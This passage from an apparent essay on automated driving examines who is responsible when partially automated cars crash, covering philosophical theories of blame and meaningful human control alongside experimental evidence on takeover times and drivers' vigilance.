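More than 99.9% of the takeovers prevented no contact, which implies over 29,000 takeovers in total. Most had nothing to do with safety, so it would be unfair to count them all as mistakes. But if one in a thousand had led to a collision, the operators would have caused about as many contacts as they prevented. The paper does not separately count collisions that followed a needless takeover, so it cannot show whether this happened.

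Waymo's operators were also paid and trained for the job. A private owner driving 15,000 km a year would need more than 22 years to cover 210,000 miles (about 338,000 km), and would have to be ready to intervene at the moment it was needed.

Even when supervision passes the test, a driver who misses a failure is not necessarily to blame. With the early software in the table, supervisors prevent 1,700 crashes, which is a good reason to have them watch, but they miss 6,800. If attentive people would have missed most of those too, blaming the driver would be a mistake in most of the crashes that still happen. Blame therefore has to depend on the particular crash, even when the averages justify asking people to watch. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would likewise excuse a driver who lacked a real chance, either in principle or in the case at hand.

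### Paying without blaming

If drivers cannot prevent a crash, somebody still has to compensate the victim. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that the users of autonomous cars share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on mileage. They argue that anyone who uses a car knowingly exposes other people to some risk, which justifies making users as a group pay for the harm but does not justify condemning the user. The scheme would cover cars that their owners had maintained, kept up to date and not tampered with.

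In the city from the earlier example, where automated cars cause 600 crashes a year at $50,000 each, this might cost $30 million a year. If 100,000 cars each travel 15,000 km a year, that comes to $300 per car, or 2 cents per kilometer. The injured people are compensated, and no court has to decide whether a particular owner should have been looking.

A shared fund could weaken the manufacturer's reason to make its cars safer, just as protecting it from liability would. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would keep manufacturers liable in cases like the Ford Pinto, which they say was sold with major safety defects that Ford knew about and considered too expensive to fix. In Ruth's story, the manager's decision to postpone the repair for the tar problem looks like such a case. The fund could pay the cyclist at once and then recover the money from the manager's company.

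Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also consider holding each user personally responsible for whatever his own car does. They reject this because a user whose car crashes has behaved like every other user and has merely been unlucky. But ordinary morality seems to let luck affect blame, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended the idea with examples from driving. In one, a sober, careful driver kills a child who runs out from behind parked cars. He will feel terrible, but he has nothing to blame himself for. If he could have stopped in time had he not been driving too fast, he is gravely to blame, while someone who drove just as fast down an empty street is only slightly to blame.

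Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that this view needs a sharp line between drivers who are at fault and drivers who are faultless, and that no such line exists. Everyone who drives puts other people at risk, often for an unimportant errand. If luck counts wherever there is any fault, even the careful driver is gravely to blame for the child's death, which almost nobody believes. If luck counts only above a certain degree of fault, a tiny increase in fault can turn a trivial lapse into a terrible wrong.

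A defender of moral luck could avoid the sudden jump by letting bad luck increase blame in proportion to the fault, so that a slight fault with a terrible result would deserve moderate blame. But this would do little to justify blaming the user of an autonomous car, whose only fault was using it. Ruth is easier to blame, because she had a duty to watch and she looked away. Still, thousands of other drivers glanced at a screen for two seconds that evening and hit nobody. If Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin are right about luck, she deserves the same mild criticism as they do.

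### Meaningful human control

A second group of philosophers and engineers, most of them at Delft University of Technology, start from control. They borrowed the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to keep control of decisions to kill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the phrase into a theory and extended it to cars. They point out that a person can be "in the loop" without controlling much, such as someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on, or someone who has a working brake pedal but too little time or information to use it well.

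Their theory sets two conditions, and a system has to meet both.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow.

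**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

A Level 2 car can meet the first condition for a long time and then suddenly fail it. Ruth wanted to get home, stay in her lane and hit nobody, and for forty minutes her car did what those reasons required. Then it treated a strip of tar as a lane marking, much as the classifier treated snow as a wolf. At that moment, the car could respond to her reasons again only if Ruth noticed the error and steered to correct it in time.

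The car does not have to follow the driver's every wish. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count the reasons of designers, lawmakers and other people, and they expect a car to obey traffic law even if its driver would rather not. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* goes further and argues that a system must track the reasons that people ought to act on. A car that tailgated because its impatient driver liked tailgating would follow his wishes but endanger the people in front.

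The tracing condition can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels answerable for its use, so it is outside meaningful human control.

Level 2 driving can easily end up the same way. The engineers know where the software fails and may assume the driver will deal with it, because the terms make her responsible. The driver knows she is responsible but does not know about the tar. If the manager in Ruth's story understood both the danger and his part in it, he meets the condition and responsibility traces to him. If he honestly believed drivers would catch the error, there is a responsibility gap.

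Santoni de Sio (2016) had already applied these ideas to partial automation in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*. He was most comfortable with a clear division of labor, in which the car drives itself on well-marked, well-mapped motorways and the person drives everywhere else. Whoever is in charge at a given time can then answer for what happens. He was more worried about Level 2 shared control. People may trust such a car too much and fail to intervene, or trust it too little and take over when they shouldn't, as the Waymo test driver apparently did. Even a conscientious driver may have too little time to understand the situation.

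The Delft group later tried to quantify the second condition. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes a table that rates four things on a six-point scale: whether anyone or anything is operating the vehicle, whether a person is involved, whether that person understands the system, and whether that person understands their moral responsibility for it. The score for each question is the best that any person achieves. A low score caps every score after it, so awareness of moral responsibility cannot make up for a poor understanding of the system. A car that could switch between manual and automated driving scored 5 and 4 on the first two questions but only 2 on each of the last two, for a final score of 2 out of 5. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, so they are useful mainly for locating the weakness,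 which in this case was understanding.

The group asked 11 Dutch driving examiners about better training as a remedy. The examiners thought that nobody currently took responsibility for making sure drivers understood these systems, but they did not want monitoring added to driving lessons. They considered it unworkable because it would take extensive training and personal qualities that not everybody has. The sample is small, though examiners judge learners' abilities for a living.

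Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, call the driver's responsibility "nominal" when the manufacturer and the law expect her to take control but she cannot. They hold that nobody should bear responsibility for something they had no control over. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) criticizes the standard definition of Level 2 for assuming that a human can perform the remaining tasks.

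Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin and the Delft group agree that responsibility requires a real ability to affect what happens. The Delft theory adds that when the driver lacks that ability, responsibility may lie with the people who designed, sold and approved the car. It does not settle how much blame any of them deserves, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues say depends on further moral and social questions.

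### The driver was warned and agreed

The main defense of the manufacturers' terms is that the driver knew what she was accepting. Tesla's manual warns that the car may swerve suddenly. Nobody made Ruth turn the software on, and she could have steered the car herself at any time. She got an easier drive in return for a promise to watch the road, and people generally have to keep their promises even when doing so is difficult.

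This is a good defense against a driver who sleeps, watches a film or ignores an alarm, because she knew the rule, could have followed it and chose not to. The defense is much weaker when the driver tried to follow the rule and could not, because agreeing to do something does not make a person able to do it. If Ruth had signed a contract to hold her breath for ten minutes, we would not call her careless for failing.

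But a person can be at fault for accepting a job she cannot do. Philosophers of responsibility usually explain this with the example of a drunk driver. He may be unable to control the car by the time he crashes, yet he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, he would be just as unable to control the car, but he would not be to blame. On this view, Ruth might be at fault for turning the software on.

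Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a closer parallel from aviation. Pilots normally leave split-second decisions to a collision-avoidance system, although they can override it. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check before the flight that the equipment will let him do his duty. If he could have checked but did not, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for the result. But no pilot can inspect everything himself, so he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed to do their job, responsibility may pass to that person. The designers also have a duty to make the pilot's check reasonably easy.

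A car buyer can check far less than a pilot can. She can read the manual, but its list of limitations is incomplete, and she would not learn from a test drive how the car handles fresh tar at dusk. She also needs to know how well she will be watching after her hundredth uneventful trip, and a warning that the car may swerve does not help her predict that. The manufacturer could find out from its records of thousands of drivers and put the answer in the manual.

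Whether Ruth is at fault also depends on how safely she would have driven herself. If the software with an imperfect supervisor has fewer crashes than she would have had on her own, turning it on was the safer choice, and she can hardly be at fault for making it. If the combination is more dangerous, turning it on may have been a mistake, but the company was in a far better position than she was to know that and sold her the software anyway.

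For these reasons the agreement cannot release the people who designed the job from responsibility. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large argue that designers have a moral responsibility to consider how their systems will affect the person who must monitor them. They repeat a warning that drivers may end up with all the accountability and none of the control, a position Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. They also say that companies that introduce automation without considering its effects on human performance arguably fail to treat drivers with respect.

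#### People who never agreed

The cyclist had not signed anything, so no agreement between Ruth and the manufacturer could waive the cyclist's claim against either of them. Santoni de Sio notes that road accidents often involve third parties who have no contract with the driver or the owner, and he gives an unknown pedestrian as the typical example. If Ruth had been the only person hurt, her agreement with the manufacturer would count for more, since people may accept risks to themselves that they may not impose on strangers.

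A defender of the duty could reply that drivers owe care to pedestrians because cars are dangerous, whether or not they have promised anything. Santoni de Sio quotes a British judge who described cars as "potentially dangerous weapons". On this view, Ruth would have had a duty to the cyclist even without Tesla-style terms. That is correct, but the duty then rests on the danger she creates and her power to reduce it, rather than on her consent, so we must ask again what she was able to do. The manufacturer creates some of the same danger, so it owes the cyclist care too.

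Automation may also raise the risk for cyclists and pedestrians in particular, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that this would be a serious objection to it. Santoni de Sio adds that if walking felt more dangerous, some people who would happily have walked might drive instead.

#### Looking away and drifting off

Someone who decides to text while the car is driving is like the man who decided to drink. She has given up her ability to respond, even though she knows she may need it and could put the phone down. But someone whose mind wanders after an uneventful hour, with her eyes still on the road, has not decided to stop paying attention. She may not even notice, because noticing would take some of the attention she has lost. If most people's minds wander under those conditions, the task explains her lapse better than her character does.

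Many real cases fall in between. A driver may set off exhausted, or realize she has missed the last two exits and carry on without a break. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that drivers can be responsible for their own alertness. They mention a rule that tired drivers must pull over, and technology that monitors alertness, but doubt either would work well enough. It seems fair to blame people for ignoring signs they noticed, such as a yawn or a warning chime, but much less fair to blame them for a lapse that came without warning.

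A driver who deliberately looks away from the road has not necessarily caused the crash that follows. Suppose a car fails to brake for a barrier, leaving the driver 2.2 seconds to react, when attentive drivers need 3 seconds. The driver is texting, the car hits the barrier, and her passenger dies. She broke the law by texting, and the state can fine her for that. But convicting her of causing the death by texting would rest on a false claim, because the passenger would have died even if she had been paying attention. She may be a worse supervisor than Ruth and still not be responsible for the death.

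### Who could not use the car

If drivers deserve blame only for failing to do what they were able to do, it seems that only people who can supervise these cars should use them. As Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin note, this rules out many elderly and disabled people, children traveling alone, and anyone who has been drinking. If the Dutch examiners are right that not everyone has the qualities needed for monitoring, it also rules out some people who drive ordinary cars well.

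Because private owners take no test of their ability to supervise an automated vehicle, the standard of the average driver is harsh on some people, perhaps including some of the older drivers to whom Tesla advertises. If an 87-year-old's reactions were too slow to catch an error that an average person could have caught, a court applying this standard would blame her for being slow. A test of supervising ability would prevent this by keeping her out of the driver's seat, but she might then lose her only way of getting to the doctor.

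Barring unfit people from supervising can also lead to deaths. A man who has been drinking cannot lawfully supervise his automated car on the way home. The rule works as intended if he takes a taxi instead. But if he would otherwise drive himself, letting the car take him might be safer for everyone, even with nobody fit to supervise it.

Under Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's shared insurance, nobody has to be fit to supervise, but the car must be safe enough to drive without help. Santoni de Sio adds that the people who stand to gain most will benefit only if they can afford the cars, or if public transport and car-sharing services use them. A blind person can already ride alone in a Waymo if she lives in a city where Waymo operates and can pay the fare.

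## How well drivers take over after a warning

In 2014 Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin could only guess how well people would step in when an automated car needed them. Researchers have since run well over a hundred experiments. Most test how well Level 3 users respond to a takeover request, which is an easier task than catching a failure that comes without a warning.

### What happens in an experiment

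In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly typical simulator study with 57 drivers at Delft University of Technology. The simulator had a driver's seat, a steering wheel, pedals and three screens, and camera glasses recorded where each driver looked. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit while the driver did a memory task. A blue box moved around a display, and in the harder versions the driver had to press a button whenever it returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier. Researchers use this task as a stand-in for reading or answering email because they can set how hard it is.

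Between 30 and 60 seconds into the drive, three beeps sounded and a message appeared on the windshield. There was a crash ahead, and the car would reach it in 7 seconds. The driver had to drop the memory task, take control, change lanes to get past the crash, and hand control back to the car. Each driver did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic levels and three levels of task difficulty.

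For each takeover, the researchers timed how long the driver took to look at the road, to press the button for manual control, and to steer or brake deliberately. They recorded how close the car came to a collision and how sharply the driver steered, braked and accelerated. They also asked the driver whether 7 seconds had been enough, how worried they had been about an accident, and how satisfied they were with their own performance.

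The researchers analyzed 466 of 513 takeovers. The ones they left out include 16 in which the driver took control before the signal or forgot to press the button. Excluding these is reasonable for measuring reaction times, but on a real motorway, forgetting to press the button could cause a crash.

### Hands, first input and awareness

An experimenter can stop timing a takeover when the driver touches the controls, first uses them deliberately, or understands the traffic. These moments can be many seconds apart.

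Touching the wheel is partly a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two experiments in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly changed from one situation to another. The review therefore defines takeover time as ending at the first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10% of its range. These thresholds exclude the small movements people make when they take hold of a wheel.

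Researchers use indirect signs to judge whether a driver has understood the traffic, because pedal sensors can't show this. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, timed when drivers signaled to change lanes, which usually means they have noticed the obstacle and decided how to avoid it. They tested 37 people aged 20 to 35 and 39 people aged 60 to 81, who read aloud from a tablet while the car drove itself at 30 or 60 mph. Twenty seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle, a voice and a red message prompted them to take over.

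In clear weather, the younger drivers had their eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 2.1 seconds on average, and the older drivers after 2.9 seconds. They made their first deliberate input after 3.1 and 4.5 seconds respectively. Across both groups, drivers took an average of 8.8 seconds to signal. They had 20 seconds available and no reason to rush, so they may have understood the road sooner than that. But someone who has started to steer may still be far from ready to change lanes.

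The difference between these measures mattered much more in fog. The older drivers' takeover time averaged 4.5 seconds in clear weather and 4.4 seconds in fog. But the two age groups together had 50 collisions or near misses in 76 drives through fog, compared with 2 in the 152 drives in clear weather and rain. The drivers could see only about 100 meters in the fog, a distance the car covers in 3.7 seconds at 60 mph. So unless they slowed down, they had been in control for well over ten seconds before they could see what they had to avoid.

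A court that learned only that a driver had "taken over" 4 seconds after the warning would therefore know little about whether he could have prevented the crash. A very quick takeover can even be a bad sign, because the driver may have wrenched the wheel after 1.5 seconds without checking the mirror, while a more careful driver would have looked first and steered after 3.5 seconds.

### How long people take

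The review by Liang and colleagues takes its main figures on takeover time from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The review describes these as 520 takeover cases, but each case is the average (or occasionally an estimate from the median) for a group of people in one experimental condition. Individual drivers' times must have varied more than these averages. The longest time came from an unusual experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, and most of them saw no need to take over immediately. In another experiment, people who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average.

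At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 meters per second, so a 7-second warning of a blocked lane comes 233 meters before the obstacle. The average driver first brakes or steers 2.72 seconds after the warning, when the car has covered about 91 meters and the obstacle is 142 meters ahead. Hard braking from this speed on a dry road takes about 80 meters, so the average driver can stop in time. A driver who first brakes more than 4.6 seconds after the warning cannot, and has to find a gap in the next lane.

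### What slows people down

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers who held a phone and drivers who did not. These comparisons are better evidence of cause than comparisons between drivers from different laboratories.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Light or message only, instead of a sound or vibration | 1.41 s longer* |
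| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or tablet | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | 1.19 s longer* |
| First takeover, instead of second | 1.00 s longer |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 s longer* |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 s longer |

*Based on five or fewer experiments.

Holding a device delays a driver's takeover far more than looking at one does, probably because the driver has to put it down and move an arm back to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not hold devices if they might need to take over urgently, and that a mounted screen could be safer.

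Drivers also take over more slowly when a warning gives them more time. Many check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, which is sensible. Takeover time therefore reflects how fast a person chooses to act as well as how fast they can, so a slow time in an easy situation is weak evidence of the person's limits.

The same distinction may explain the confusing results on age. Across six experiments that compared younger and older people, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference, even though reactions generally slow with age. Older drivers may get less absorbed in a film or respond more cautiously. Li and colleagues, however, had drivers read aloud the whole time and found that the older group was 0.7 seconds slower. The older group also had 17 collisions or near misses in snow, compared with 6 for the younger group. The oldest person they tested was 81, so the experiment provides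 little evidence about the 87-year-old in Tesla's promotional video.

The type of hazard may matter more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested 38 drivers in six conditions. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed car blocking a lane. Beforehand, the driver was doing nothing, having a conversation or doing a memory task. The researchers measured the time from the driver's first input until the car had passed the hazard or stopped. With no other task, this took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed car. Conversation and the memory task changed the time by less than a second. Because timing began at the first input, the results don't show whether the tasks delayed the driver's response. They do show that a takeover can take several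 times longer to finish than to start.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Takeover times have a lopsided distribution because a few people take much longer than the rest. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites this result and Eriksson and Stanton's advice to publish the whole distribution instead of an average.

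Most papers give only the average takeover time and the standard deviation, a measure of spread. To estimate how many drivers are slow, we have to assume a shape for the distribution. The log-normal curve is a reasonable choice because it excludes negative times and has a long tail of slow ones. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted the averages from different experiments better than a symmetrical bell curve. We are assuming that individual drivers' times follow it too.

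Across all four kinds of weather, the younger drivers in Li and colleagues' experiment had a mean takeover time of 3.61 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times are log-normal, the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with

σ² = ln(1 + (1.79 / 3.61)²) ≈ 0.22, so σ ≈ 0.47, and

μ = ln(3.61) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.17.

The natural logarithm of 7 is 1.95, which is 1.65 standard deviations above μ. About 5% of a bell curve lies above that point, so about 5% of the younger drivers would take more than 7 seconds. The same calculation for the older group, with a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds, gives about 8%.

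| Estimated share of drivers | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than their own group's average | 41% | 42% |
| Slower than 4.6 s (too late to stop in the 120 km/h example) | 23% | 36% |
| Slower than 7 s | 5% | 8% |
| Slower than 10 s | 1% | 1% |

These percentages are probably too high for a real 7-second warning. Li and colleagues' drivers had 20 seconds, and many would have hurried with less time. Still, the table shows the problem with basing a minimum warning time on the average, whether an engineer or a legislature sets it. Suppose a car allowed the younger group exactly 3.61 seconds to take over, plus just enough time to steer around the obstacle. The average driver would manage, but 41% of the group would run out of time.

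Those drivers may have done nothing wrong. They were reading, as a Level 3 car permits, and they responded when it signaled. If a manufacturer chooses a warning time that it knows will be too short for one driver in twenty, it seems unfair to put all the blame on that driver. A driver who ignored the signal and kept reading is more to blame, but the takeover time alone may not distinguish the two.

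Conditions that raise the average takeover time also tend to increase the variation between drivers. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so where drivers are slow on average, the slowest are likely to be very slow. Crashes depend on these slowest drivers, and the rarest cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, may not follow any curve fitted to data from alert volunteers. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues say they cannot establish a safe warning time from their data.

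### Too little time and too much

When drivers have very little time to take over, they act fast and often badly. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues at 120 km/h, drivers took over in 2.1 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds and in 2.9 seconds when they had 7. Those with 5 seconds still had less time left for the maneuver, even though they reacted sooner. The review by Liang and colleagues links tight time limits to overreactions and, in the worst case, collisions.

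More warning time helps only up to a point, because a driver who has already looked around and taken the wheel gains little from another ten seconds. A very early warning can also seem like a false alarm if the driver looks up and sees an empty road, and ignoring it would be dangerous. Drivers who take over long before they need to must also stop reading and drive a stretch that the car could have handled, which is inefficient and annoying.

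Liang and colleagues therefore propose that results follow an upside-down U, improving as the time budget grows and then gradually declining. They have not measured this curve, and the evidence for its two ends is uneven. Too little time can cause a crash, while too much mostly reduces comfort and efficiency, with some risk from signals that drivers disbelieve. But in one experiment the review describes, elderly participants preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

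The best time budget is also hard to determine. The review lists eleven experiments that led to a recommended budget, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was the longest tested or longer still, and two of those eight tested only one budget. Comparing 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not whether 10 would be better still. Wan and Wu tested a wider range, from 3 to 60 seconds, and found 10 seconds acceptable.

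Seven seconds has nevertheless become the usual choice in research. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, notes that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers on the road 10 seconds. By the rough estimate above, the extra 3 seconds would cut the share of younger drivers who have not yet responded from 5% to about 1%.

### Awareness and spare capacity

Two drivers who get the same warning in the same traffic can respond very differently. Liang and colleagues used their 466 simulator takeovers to test two explanations. One is situational awareness, or how well a driver has kept track of the road, which they measured with questionnaires and eye movements. The other is spare capacity, or how much ability a driver has left after meeting the demands of the moment. They measured it partly by asking drivers to rate how capable they had felt and how demanding the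 takeover had been, then subtracting the second rating from the first.

The researchers used a computer model to predict each driver's times from things like age, experience and driving style, then checked how much adding awareness or spare capacity improved the predictions. Adding awareness reduced the error by 9% for the time to press the button and 10% for the time to look at the road, while adding spare capacity made no reliable difference to either. For takeover time, adding spare capacity reduced the error by 12% and adding awareness reduced it by 6%, but awareness didn't reliably improve the predictions once the model included spare capacity.

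So a driver can look up promptly and still be slow to act if the situation is more than they can comfortably handle. A monitoring camera that checks only whether the driver's eyes are on the road would not detect this. Liang found in the same data that drivers with less spare capacity also steered, braked and accelerated more sharply. But neither awareness nor spare capacity improved the prediction of how close the car came to a collision.

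One weakness of this evidence is that drivers rated themselves after each takeover. Someone who had just braked in a panic would probably call the task demanding and say they had not felt very capable, so the bad takeover may have caused the low rating. Azimi and colleagues give another reason to be careful with such ratings. Their drivers reported less mental demand when they had been doing a memory task than when they had been doing nothing, the opposite of what one would expect if the task had used up their capacity.

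### How to make takeovers go well

Most people in these experiments take over well when they have enough warning and a clear view. Li and colleagues' volunteers were reading aloud when the signal came, and half of them were over 60, yet they very rarely came close to crashing in clear weather or rain. This is good evidence for the manufacturers' side. People can generally meet a duty to respond to a signal 20 seconds ahead on a clear day, and it can be fair to blame someone who doesn't.

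The warning should include a sound or a vibration, because a driver who is watching a film can easily overlook a light on the dashboard. Beyond that, Zhang and colleagues expect little from new kinds of signal and would rather see effort go into preparing and training drivers. People were one second faster the second time they took over, and a car at 120 km/h travels 33 meters in that time. A manufacturer could let buyers practice a few takeovers before they rely on the system, although none of these experiments retested drivers months later to see whether the benefit had lasted.

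A car could also adjust the warning to the driver. The review by Liang and colleagues proposes the formula

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer,

where the buffer is the time for steering around the obstacle and for errors in the prediction. In the experiments they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65. In a separate experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, which tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' limit.

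Suppose the car predicts that a driver will take 2.5 seconds to take over while watching the road and 4.5 seconds while holding a tablet. With a 6-second buffer, it would signal 8.5 or 10.5 seconds ahead, so at 120 km/h it would have to detect the problem from 283 or 350 meters away. That is easy for the end of the approved stretch of motorway, which is on the map, but may be impossible for a mattress that has just fallen off a truck. Liang's thesis leaves such sudden hazards to the car, which would have to brake or stop by itself.

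Predicting takeover time is difficult too. The best model in the 2025 experiment was typically off by about 1.1 seconds, even though it used the drivers' own ratings. A real car wouldn't have those ratings, because it would have to make its prediction before the driver took over. The buffer can cover an error of 1.1 seconds, but not one of ten seconds. Adaptive warnings are promising but still need testing with real drivers.

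### The limits of simulators

Only 5 of the 129 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' collection used a real car. Researchers usually use simulators because no ethics board would let them drive volunteers toward a real crash at 120 km/h, and because a simulator can repeat the same emergency for everyone. But people who know that a crash will do no harm may respond less urgently than they would on the road.

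Other features of the experiments make people seem better at taking over than they would be in ordinary driving. The volunteers know that they are there to take over. In the Delft experiment, they were told to respond immediately, and the signal came within a minute, nine times in a row. An owner might go weeks without a signal and then get one at the end of a tiring day. Some researchers also leave out people who never respond, which removes the worst failures from the average.

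The volunteers are often young as well. The 38 drivers in Azimi and colleagues' experiment were 28 on average. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in a more realistic simulator, with the cockpit of a real BYD Han inside a curved screen, but the 41 drivers came from a local university and were 23 on average.

Liang and colleagues note in their review that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, although their real-road figures come from manufacturers' test drivers, who are not typical drivers. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are more reliable about the direction of an effect than about its exact size. Simulator studies are therefore fairly good evidence that holding a phone slows takeovers, but much weaker evidence that 10 seconds is enough for a tired owner on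 a real motorway.

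## How well drivers catch failures that come without a warning

People in takeover experiments get a signal when they need to act. A Level 2 driver often has to notice the danger, realize that the car won't deal with it, and steer or brake in time, all without a signal. Psychologists have studied the first task since the Second World War. In the experiments on cars, drivers often fail to realize that the car won't deal with the danger.

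### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. In his laboratory version of the job, volunteers watched a pointer move around a plain white dial in regular jumps and reported the occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. They define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical events, and their example is driving down a long, straight highway with little traffic. Supervising a car on a quiet motorway is closer to Mackworth's task than supervising one in rush-hour city traffic, where something is always happening.

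Psychologists still disagree about why accuracy falls. People may become worse at seeing the signal or more reluctant to report it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent analyses in which reluctance and brief lapses of attention predicted the decline more reliably than loss of sensitivity to the signal. For a supervisor, reluctance would mean seeing a cyclist but needing more convincing before grabbing the wheel.

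The decline can start well before half an hour. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) found it in sessions of about 12 minutes, in which people tracked a moving target in a driving-like task while responding to some signals and ignoring others. They were busy, so boredom cannot be the only cause. Drivers' minds also wander often. In a one-hour simulated city and suburban drive, *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving* (2026) recorded mind-wandering rates of 49% among drivers with a risky style and 36% among safe drivers.

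Greenlee and colleagues tested vigilance in a simulated Level 2 car. For 40 minutes, drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. Overall they did about as well as people driving manually, but they got worse faster, with more false alarms and more trouble telling dangerous situations from harmless ones. Defenders of supervision can cite the overall result, but critics can point to the faster decline, which matters more on a long motorway trip than on a 15-minute commute.

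### Why better automation can make a worse supervisor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with operators of industrial plants. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, but they leave people the parts they can't automate. Those parts include watching the machine, which Mackworth had shown people do badly, and taking over when it fails. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand loses practice, yet she has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training operators.

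If a car's software made fewer mistakes, the driver would correct it less often. She would then get less practice, have less reason to look closely, and keep worse track of what the car was about to do. When the software did make a mistake, she would be less prepared to respond.

The mistakes also change because engineers use safety drivers' interventions to find and fix faults, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions*, their guidance on automated vehicles. The faults that are easy for a person to spot get fixed first, so those that remain tend to be the ones people are bad at spotting. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a driver who knows failures are rare may mistake an early sign of one for a false alarm.

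Improving the software can make the car safer overall even if supervisors then catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year and supervisors catch 95% of them, so 50 get through. If engineers then cut the errors to 100, 5 would get through at the same catch rate, and 30 would get through if supervisors caught only 70%. The catch rate would have to fall to 50% for 50 errors to get through again. Supervisors would then miss half of the failures, but their legal duty would be unchanged.

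### Crashing with eyes on the object

In the best-known experiments on whether people catch such failures, researchers from Volvo Cars observed 106 drivers on test tracks. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) in two of the three experiments crashed into an object they were looking at. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later used the videos of those 76 drivers to time each driver's actions in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

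Each person sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car around a track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Beforehand, the researchers explained that the system had limits, gave objects in the lane as an example, and told people to step in whenever necessary. Sixteen people got these instructions in writing and the other 60 in a classroom. During the drive, anyone who looked away too long or too often got a dashboard reminder.

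After 30 uneventful minutes, the car crested a hill and a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, came into view 206 meters ahead. The lead car then hid the object for several seconds before swerving out of the lane and exposing it again, about 60 meters and 3 seconds away. The automation did not brake or warn the driver. Hard braking from 70 km/h takes about 27 meters on a dry road, so a driver who braked within about 1.7 seconds of the object reappearing could have stopped in time. There was also room to steer around it.

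All but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds. Even so, a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, almost half never steered, and none braked.

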